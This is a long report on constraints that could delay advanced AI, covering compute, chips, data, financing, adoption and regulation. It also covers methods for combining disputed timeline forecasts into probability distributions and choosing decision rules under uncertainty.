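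Companies may not want to use all the capacity in the example for one training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The capacity in the example would cover about 70 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Final training runs may be a small part of what a leading company does with its chips, so a limit on compute could slow progress mainly by restricting experiments and model use.

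### Chips

Chip supply now looks like a tighter limit than power. In 2024, the tightest bottlenecks in production were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers have expanded, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, still found that demand exceeded supply.

Luke Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will gradually slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

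The supply of AI chips can still jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. That quarter's shipments, equivalent to 2 million H100s, exceeded all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3.4-fold. Both figures are rough, and the demand estimate relies on indirect evidence such as Google's traffic. But there are signs of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% during early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours and that OpenAI began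 closing its video service, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged.

A shortage like this forces a company to choose between serving customers and doing research. More efficient methods make that tradeoff less severe. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown nearly twice as much as its raw computing power.

The leading companies have so far avoided the full effect of limited chip production by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share becomes 80% in just under five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, that takes about three years. Their growth must then slow to match chip production. At 2.5-fold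 annual growth, a tenfold increase in compute takes 2.5 years, compared with 1.7 years at fourfold growth.

### Training data

#### Human-written text

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, so the supply of that text limits how far they can scale up this stage. In the best-known estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Two years later they put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and the date between 2026 and 2032. The estimated date moved back partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well and to train on the same text several times.

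Whether there is enough text depends on the size of the training run. A common rule of thumb is that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (its learned numbers), and that each token takes about six operations per parameter. A run of C operations then needs about √(C ÷ 0.3) tokens. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI projected would need about 820 trillion, nearly three times the stock.

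Many developers train on more text than the rule specifies, because smaller models trained this way cost less to run. Even so, the supply of human text probably doesn't limit the Claude models Kaplan described, but it would limit much larger ones. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected images, video and audio to roughly triple the available data, which would just about cover the gap.

#### Feedback on work that is hard to check

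The newer shortage concerns practice, in which developers improve a model that has already learned from text by setting it tasks and rewarding good results. This works well when a computer can check the answer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate large numbers of mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers are verified and use them as training data. Developers also build virtual environments where a model can practise a task millions of times. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in four hours by playing against itself.

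Work with slower and less certain feedback, such as management or medicine, is harder to practise in this way. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that even AI research depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments are worth running. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would probably fail, and a series of such delays could add several years.

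Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, also reports a shortage of people. To build an environment that trains models to resist attacks, the company needs experts in attacking models, and there are few of them. He warns that companies that rush the work will "just produce slop".

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the main reply. People learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so efficient learning must be possible, and automated researchers might soon discover how to achieve it. A system that had quickly mastered law, games and drug discovery would have a general way of learning, and might need only a few real examples in each new field. Davidson also expects money to help. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses they use about 20% of their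 compute to generate more.

Neither side has a decisive example yet. Synthetic data has worked in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and Reed does not dispute this. Self-driving cars support the sceptics, since developers needed many years and could not let the cars learn by crashing, but those developers didn't have today's general-purpose models. Transformer quotes Dwarkesh Patel, a prominent sceptic, as expecting models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030.

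A planner can reasonably expect this shortage to delay TED-AI more than SAR. AI companies employ the relevant experts for AI research, and computers can check much of the work, but TED-AI also covers fields where neither is true. The size of the delay is very uncertain. Davidson's side expects months, while Reed's side expects anything from a few years to decades.

### Money

Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The New Carlisle site cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI grew from 1.9 GW to 12 GW, the extra capacity would cost between $320 billion and $500 billion at those prices, whether OpenAI paid for it directly or rented it from companies that did.

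Most of the money comes from a few very large firms. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the four spent in 2025.

Alphabet and Meta now spend more on capital projects than their businesses generate in cash, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). This means their free cash flow is negative. They have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to cover the difference, so they depend more on what investors think.

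Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite share index fell by 5.5%. Reuters reported worries about financing and about returns on AI spending in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, had listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI trends might break.

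Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The rise in the company's annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 supports that view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. But the paper predates the fall in share prices, and Anthropic relies on suppliers that also have to raise money.

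Even confident investors will eventually reach a limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if total spending more than doubled every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, nearly 4% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

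### How much a funding cut would move the dates

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The next round of scaling, comparable to that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT, would then take 20 to 25 years. If AI has not reached crucial levels of ability by about 2030, it could take decades more to do so.

This conclusion depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute. Kaplan stated that better algorithms have driven recent growth in capabilities more than compute has, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses for training. If so, outsiders have probably also underestimated its algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that algorithms improve roughly three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et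 al., 2025) estimates about sixfold.

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, and spending on new chips then stops growing. The same spending still buys about 30% more computing power each year because chips keep improving. If no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. After three years it is 4.5 times its original size, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling.

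If progress depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, an event that was three years away would arrive later by these amounts:

| Progress in algorithms after the freeze | Time until the event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at sixfold a year | 3.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Continues at threefold a year | 4.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Starts at threefold, then slows in step with compute | 8.8 years | 5.8 years |

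The delay varies by a factor of seven, depending almost entirely on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms without a fast-growing supply of compute. Kaplan's account doesn't settle this. Kaplan gives algorithms the larger role, which favours a short delay, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests the delay would be long.

Some algorithms also help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times. Part of the progress credited to such a technique comes from the growth in compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this effect is small if companies measure their algorithms every few months, as he guesses they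 do, but no company has published the data that would show it.

The actual delay probably lies between the extremes in the table, perhaps nearer the short end, since Anthropic has improved its models quickly without very large training runs. A freeze would also delay nearer events less. Under the same assumptions, an event one year away would slip by between about three months and a year, and leading companies might avoid part of that delay by buying chips that weaker competitors could no longer afford. A funding cut in 2027 would therefore have little effect on a forecast of SAR for that year, but it could push a forecast for the early 2030s back by several years.

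### Adoption

AI can change the economy only as fast as people put it to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work, where organisations most need to trust it.

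The evidence on use is mixed. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen. Anthropic's revenue shows that some customers will adopt AI very quickly when it does something they value, and much of that demand is for coding tools.

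Some delays would remain even if every organisation wanted to move quickly. A trial of a drug that slows ageing might have to run for 60 years, however intelligent its designers were. Transformer reports that people on both sides of the argument about data accept that such delays exist.

Slow adoption mainly delays the last of the three stages, societal transformation. It could also delay capability indirectly, because customers' payments help fund the next generation of chips. A labour ministry should therefore weight adoption heavily in its forecast, while a security chief at an AI company can mostly ignore it.

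### Restraint by law or agreement

People could also decide to slow AI down. Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three that would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) covers a more drastic one.

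| Proposal | Distinctive terms | What it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Release, though perhaps not use inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development itself |
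| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Development itself |

The last column matters because a rule about releases may not affect the event a planner is tracking. If a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, SAR could arrive on the original date and the public would learn of it later.

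The Democrats' victory in the November elections made strong legislation more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A planner should probably put a low probability on a binding federal limit taking effect in 2027 and a higher probability on one taking effect later.

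Companies might also restrain themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, a company could make its AI more capable without crossing a limit.

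International agreements face a related difficulty. Most plans for verifying them involve monitoring large concentrations of chips. In a forum post, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) worries that Kaplan's figures undermine this approach, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Based on the Llama 3.1 figures, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 40,000 H100s for 72 days and about 68 MW of power, a sixteenth of the capacity at New Carlisle.

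A commenter replied that Kaplan was describing "most" of Anthropic's models, so its most capable ones may have used more. A small cluster is also of limited use without the algorithms, and companies need far more compute to discover the algorithms than to apply them once. Monitoring would probably still slow the leaders, but become less effective as the algorithms spread.

The concentration of AI compute in the US makes restraint somewhat easier. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A US law could therefore slow most of the world's largest projects without an international treaty, at least for a few years.

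### Delays, caps and limits that AI might remove

A delay postpones an event by roughly the time needed to complete some task, such as building a power station. A cap holds an input, or its rate of growth, at a certain level until something changes. More capable AI might remove either, so a limit that looks firm today could disappear while a forecast still depends on it.

| Limit | Delay or cap | Events it affects most | Could more capable AI remove it? |
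|---|---|---|---|
| Power and grid connections | Delay of about one to five years per project | Events that need much more compute | Partly, through software and chips that do more with each watt |
| Chip production | Cap on growth, recently about 2.5-fold a year | Events after about 2028 | Partly, through better designs and software; new factories would still take time |
| Human-written text | Cap on the first stage of training | Events that need much larger models | Probably, through synthetic data and more efficient learning |
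| Feedback on hard-to-check work | Delay of months to decades | TED-AI | Disputed; this is the main disagreement between Davidson and Reed |
| Money | Cap on growth once investors stop increasing their spending | Events more than two or three years away | Yes, if AI earns enough or speeds up economic growth |
| Adoption | Delay of years to decades | Societal transformation | Partly, by helping organisations to change |
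| Slow physical experiments | Delay set by the process under study | Medical and industrial change | Only partly, through better simulations and fewer failed trials |
| Law or agreement | Delay if temporary, cap if lasting | Whichever stage the rules cover | Not directly, but efficient algorithms could make the rules harder to enforce |

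## Combining opposing forces into a range of dates

A planner who has estimated how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and what could slow it down, still has to turn those estimates into dates. Simply subtracting the slowdown from the speedup is unreliable when the two are strong and nearly equal, because the date depends on the difference between them, and a modest error in either estimate is large compared with that difference.

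### A toy model

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Suppose the goal is eight years away at today's pace. Let x be progress, measured in years of work at that pace, so x is 0 today and 8 at the goal. The speed is 1 today, and as x grows, feedback raises it and drag lowers it. If c is feedback minus drag, the speed at x is 1 + cx.

At that speed, a small step dx takes dx ÷ (1 + cx) years. Adding up the steps from 0 to 8 gives an arrival time of ln(1 + 8c)/c years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If c is zero, the speed never changes and reaching the goal takes eight years.

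| c (feedback minus drag) | Speed on reaching the goal | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 16.1 |
| −0.125 or below | Progress stalls first | Never |

Suppose a planner puts feedback at 0.5, give or take 0.1, and drag at the same. These ranges are much narrower than the published estimates of research feedback, yet c could still be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. If every value of c in that range is equally likely, the 10th percentile is 5.2 years, the median is 8 and the 80th percentile is 27. In 19% of cases the goal is never reached, so the 80% interval has no upper end.

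Errors of this size would matter little if the forces did not oppose each other. With no drag, feedback between 0.4 and 0.6 would put arrival 2.9 to 3.6 years away.

The results are lopsided because the time remaining is the distance left divided by the speed of progress. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 shortens the wait by about two years, while lowering it to −0.1 lengthens it by about eight. Fast progress can bring the date no closer than the present, but slow progress can delay it without limit. Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI has a similar long right tail.

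The range of dates is also narrower when the goal is closer. If the goal were two years away instead of eight, the same range of c would give arrival times of 1.7 to 2.6 years, because the forces would have little time to change the speed. This is one reason to trust a date for SAR more than a date for TED-AI or a transformed economy, even when all three come from the same model.

Real models are sensitive in the same way. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, in large part because it used a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes a related dispute over how strongly the trend in time horizons curves upwards, which can lead to vastly different dates. Mowshowitz argues more generally that past observations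 are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

The toy model assumes that the starting speed and the distance to the goal are known, that c is constant, and that nobody reacts to the forces. Its "never" means only that progress stalls along the current route, whereas in reality people would look for another one. Progress in the model also grows no faster than exponentially, so the model can't produce the runaway acceleration that some forecasters expect.

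### Forces that move together

The 19% chance of never arriving depends on an assumption about how the two errors are related. Every value of c is equally likely if feedback is strong exactly when drag is weak. Other relationships give very different ranges, even though each force still lies between 0.4 and 0.6:

| How feedback and drag are related | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Never |
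|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is high exactly when the other is low | 5.2 years | 8 years | 27 years | 19% |
| Independent | 5.7 years | 8 years | 12 years | 7% |
| Always equal | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years | 0% |

A planner should therefore ask what could affect both forces at once. If clever analysis can replace many experiments, feedback is stronger and a shortage of chips matters less, which widens the range. Strong feedback would also attract money for more chips. But it might alarm governments into imposing limits, and then feedback and drag would rise together and partly cancel out.

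Another link exists because research uses up easy ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who built Biological Anchors and now works at METR, traces its effect on the doubled pace at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
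2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments has not sped up, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the uplift to labour that is needed to sustain it might be about tenfold.

The last step matters most for forecasting. A planner who projects feedback from recent data but assumes that research gets harder at the old yearly rate will predict a date that is too early. The toy model avoids this error by making drag depend on progress rather than on time.

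Estimates of two forces can also be linked when the forces are not. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits research feedback into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than before, and the other two slightly stronger. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour must explain the faster progress by arguing either that a given amount of effort produces more progress than people thought, or that hiring or experimental compute also grew faster. A forecaster who accepts that the pace of progress doubled therefore can't consistently choose the sceptical value for every stage.

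### Limits that take effect later

A limit that has no effect today can still have the largest effect on the forecast. In the toy model with c at 0.2, the first half of the journey takes 2.9 years, and by then the speed is 1.8. If a shortage of chips then cuts the speed back to 1, the second half takes four years, and the whole journey takes 6.9 years instead of 4.8. If the shortage cuts the speed to a quarter of today's, the whole journey takes 18.9 years. The data would look the same in all these cases for almost three years.

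When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they estimated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But they expected growth in training compute and the human workforce to slow, which would reduce the pace of progress before counting any help from AI.

A delayed limit can also split a forecast into two peaks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the speed of recent progress, explains why some people inside AI companies have described their timelines this way. Companies are buying chips at a rate they can sustain for only a few more years. AGI could arrive during that expansion, or much later if the expansion ends first. The post describes the two peaks as a little overstated, but a planner who expects them should not plan for the median. If 45% of the probability falls before 2032, 10% between 2032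 and 2040, and 45% later, the median is 2036, one of the least likely years in the forecast.

### Removing a condition

Many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A planner who can't count on that has to combine two cases:

chance of the event = (chance without a slowdown × chance of no slowdown) + (chance with a slowdown × chance of a slowdown)

If an event has a 50% chance of happening without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25, or 37.5%. If the event still had a 10% chance during a slowdown, the total would be 40%.

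The same calculation applies to Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. A slowdown that takes effect during 2027 looks unlikely, so a planner might give it a 10% chance. If such a slowdown would rule out TED-AI before 2028, the range falls to about 32–59%.

This arithmetic assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether or not the event would otherwise happen. Of 100 equally likely futures, 50 would contain the event if nobody interfered. If 25 slowdowns are spread evenly across all 100, they prevent the event in 12.5 of those 50, which leaves the 37.5%. But governments are more likely to act when AI is visibly advancing. If all 25 slowdowns fell in futures that would have contained the event, its chance would be only 25%. The right figure is probably between 25% and 37.5%.

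An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs separate forecasts with and without a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker learns little from a forecast of 20% about whether a particular action would change it, and they recommend asking how timelines would differ under different policies. A graduate choosing a career has no influence over a slowdown, and so needs a single forecast that combines both cases.

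### Forecasts that change what they predict

Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues recount that the semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around the law, and that companies, investors and governments used it to coordinate research and spending. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up that pace.

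A forecast that powerful AI will arrive early can make an early arrival more likely, but it can also make one less likely. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause because they expect SAR in 2027. If governments and companies took that advice, SAR would not arrive in 2027, but that would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly people respond. In an invented example, a respected forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening without a slowdown. A slowdown would prevent the event, and the chance of one is half the figure the forecaster publishes. Publishing 50% creates a 25% chance of a slowdown, so the true chance of the event is 37.5%. Publishing 37.5% instead causes less alarm, so the true chance rises to about 41%. The published figure equals the true chance only at 40%, which creates a 20% chance of a slowdown and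 so makes the chance of the event 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

Nobody knows the real response to a forecast well enough to do this calculation. A planner can still avoid counting that response twice by checking whether the forecast already includes it. For example, a forecast made after investors responded to earlier forecasts includes some of their extra spending.

### The case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord concludes in the Forethought essay that planners should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, partly because well-informed people have disagreed for years. These people draw on different fields, evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can fully judge. Ord argues that to hold a narrow range, a planner would have to think it very unlikely that some of them see things more clearly than the planner does, even though this happens about half the time among equals.

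Individual experts are also uncertain about their own forecasts. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their probability curves had similar shapes and overlapped a lot. In Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts that year, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years.

Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord also suggests that a planner could reasonably combine the three forecasts from 2023 into a mixture, which averages the probabilities the forecasters give to each year.

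A mixture is a better way to combine conflicting forecasts than an average of their dates. Suppose one forecaster is sure transformative AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure it will arrive between 2048 and 2052. A mixture gives each period half the probability, whereas averaging their central dates gives 2040, which both forecasters consider impossible.

A wide range of possible dates doesn't justify choosing whichever one is convenient. Ord compares an official who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not.

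Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement Ord describes, because the three forecasters in 2023 answered the same question.

### Are the forecasters equally well informed?

Ord's argument from disagreement is strongest when the people who disagree are equally likely to be right. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, and the results are some reason to give AI experts and company leaders more weight than superforecasters.

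Giving forecasters unequal weights shifts their combined forecast less than one might expect. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2060 and another gives 50%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 70%. If the planner trusts the first forecaster four times as much as the second, it rises only to 82%, so the 90th percentile still falls after 2060. To remove the probability that the second forecaster adds after 2060, the planner would have to be almost certain that this forecaster was wrong. A good record over 18 months can't justify that certainty, particularly when the remaining dispute is about events that no record covers.

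Weighting forecasts by how many people hold them creates the opposite problem. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that many people who work on AI and AI safety, or belong to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, have come to share the view that AI will automate AI research within a few years, superintelligence will follow quickly, and the world will change soon afterwards. Williams takes this view seriously and notes that very well-informed people hold it. But because they did not reach it independently, their forecasts belong in a mixture as one group with a single weight.

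### Should the evidence from late 2026 narrow the range?

A range that runs to 100 years could look out of date. Ord wrote in early 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

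We can test this objection with the toy model. In the table below, the goal is eight years away at the old pace, c is again equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, and the starting speed varies. The second row uses METR's estimate across all developers, and the third uses its main estimate for Anthropic.

| Starting speed | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
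| 1 | 5.2 years | 8 years | Never | 19% |
| 1.4 | 4.1 years | 5.7 years | 15 years | 6% |
| 1.9 | 3.2 years | 4.2 years | 7 years | 0% |

The objection is partly right. If the faster pace is real and lasts, it brings the date forward and removes most of the right tail, because progress can continue despite more drag before it stalls. But a planner does not know which row applies. Giving each row a one-third chance produces a median of 5.7 years and an 80% interval from about 3.6 to 20 years, with an 8% chance of never arriving.

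Other evidence from November also supports a smaller adjustment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This supports earlier dates, but with a wider range around them because the improvement is hard to measure.

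Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. They don't bear on the milder view that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way".

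Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the recent evidence "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who moved their dates earlier because of METR's assessment should have moved them partway back after OpenAI's survey.

The disagreement has also narrowed, though some remains. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

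Because most of this evidence concerns AI research, it justifies a much narrower range of dates for SAR but only a moderately narrower one for TED-AI and transformation. Someone who starts from Ord's curve should probably move its median from 2038 to several years earlier. They should still leave at least 10% of the probability after 2045, because the evidence from 2026 provides little information about limits that have yet to take effect.

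### Building a distribution

With the event fixed and some forecasts to hand, a planner can build a distribution in an afternoon:

1. Write down a first guess before consulting the forecasts again. It will show later how much of the result comes from other people.
2. Restate each forecast as the chance that the chosen event happens by each of several dates. Adjust for differences in definition, and keep the assumption of no slowdown for now.
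3. Group forecasts that share people, data or methods, and give each group a weight. Check that at least one group represents a world in which feedback wins and at least one a world in which limits win.
4. Average the probabilities at each date, using the weights.
5. Estimate the chance that a slowdown will be preventing the event at each date, and reduce the averages accordingly.
6. Look at both ends of the result. If a date outside the 80% interval would not be very surprising, widen it.
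7. Change the weights and see how far the answer moves.

The table applies this to TED-AI for a planner at the end of 2026. All the inputs are invented, and the final row assumes a slowdown is equally likely whether or not TED-AI would otherwise have arrived.

| Chance of TED-AI by the end of | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (weight 40%) | 50% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
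| Middle group (weight 35%) | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Late group (weight 25%) | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Weighted average | 25% | 49% | 65% | 79% | 90% |
| Chance that a slowdown is preventing it | 5% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Overall chance | 23% | 39% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

Without a slowdown, the median arrival date is early 2031. Allowing for a slowdown moves it to early 2035, and this four-year difference comes entirely from a judgement about politics. The 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2060.

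A colleague who trusts the late group more might swap the weights of the early and late groups. The chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 then falls from 23% to 17%, and the median moves to 2037. Both planners still have to prepare for arrival next year and for arrival decades from now, although they disagree about how likely each is.

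## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are disputed

A planner with a range of possible arrival dates still has to choose what to do, often together with colleagues who disagree about the dates. A decision rule is a method for making that choice. The best-known rule requires a probability for every possible future. Others require only the result of each option in each future, which appeals to people who can't agree on the probabilities.

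### One choice under four rules

Suppose a funder must commit a budget now, and the value of the work depends on whether TED-AI arrives early (by the end of 2030), in a middle period (2031 to 2045) or late (after 2045, if ever). Urgent work, such as testing current models for dangerous abilities, pays off within a year or two. Slow-building work, such as training new researchers, takes a decade or more. The funder can also choose a mix. These payoffs are illustrative, and higher is better:

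| Option | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-building work | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Mix | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each future weighted by its probability. If the odds of early, middle and late arrival are 30%, 40% and 30%, urgent work has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2, or 5.6. The funder picks the option with the highest figure, which depends heavily on the odds:

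| Odds (early/middle/late) | Urgent work | Slow-building work | Mix | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/40/30 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7.3 | Mix |
| 70/20/10 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 7.1 | Urgent work |
| 10/30/60 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 | Slow-building work |

The other three rules don't require probabilities. The second row below uses regret. If AI arrives late, for example, the best option yields 12 and the mix yields 8, so the mix has a regret of 4.

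| Rule | What the funder looks for | Urgent work | Slow-building work | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The highest worst payoff | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Minimax regret | The lowest maximum regret | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Robust satisficing | The most futures with a good enough payoff (here, at least 5) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three lead to the mix, but this agreement depends on the payoffs. The table assumes that the mix is worth more than the average of the other two options, perhaps because the first projects of each kind are the most valuable. If it were worth exactly the average, its payoffs would be 5.5, 6 and 7. Its expected value would then always fall between those of the other two options, so it could never be the single best choice by that measure. At 30/40/30, expected value would favour slow-building work while the other three rules would still favour the mix, so the choice of rule would decide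 how the funder spent the money.

### Maximin and the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald put the first two of these rules into a general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He accepted that someone who knows the probabilities can choose the option with the best average result, but in many problems the probabilities are unknown or may not exist. For those cases he proposed minimising the largest risk, which he defined as the expected loss plus the cost of gathering information. He wrote that this "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution". Maximin applies the same idea to payoffs.

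Wald also showed that, under general conditions, a planner who follows this rule chooses as if they believed the least favourable odds, meaning those under which the best achievable expected value is lowest. In the funder's table, these odds give late arrival no chance. One example is 20/80/0, where the mix has the highest expected value, at only 7. A funder who uses maximin to avoid arguing about dates therefore acts like someone who has ruled out late arrival.

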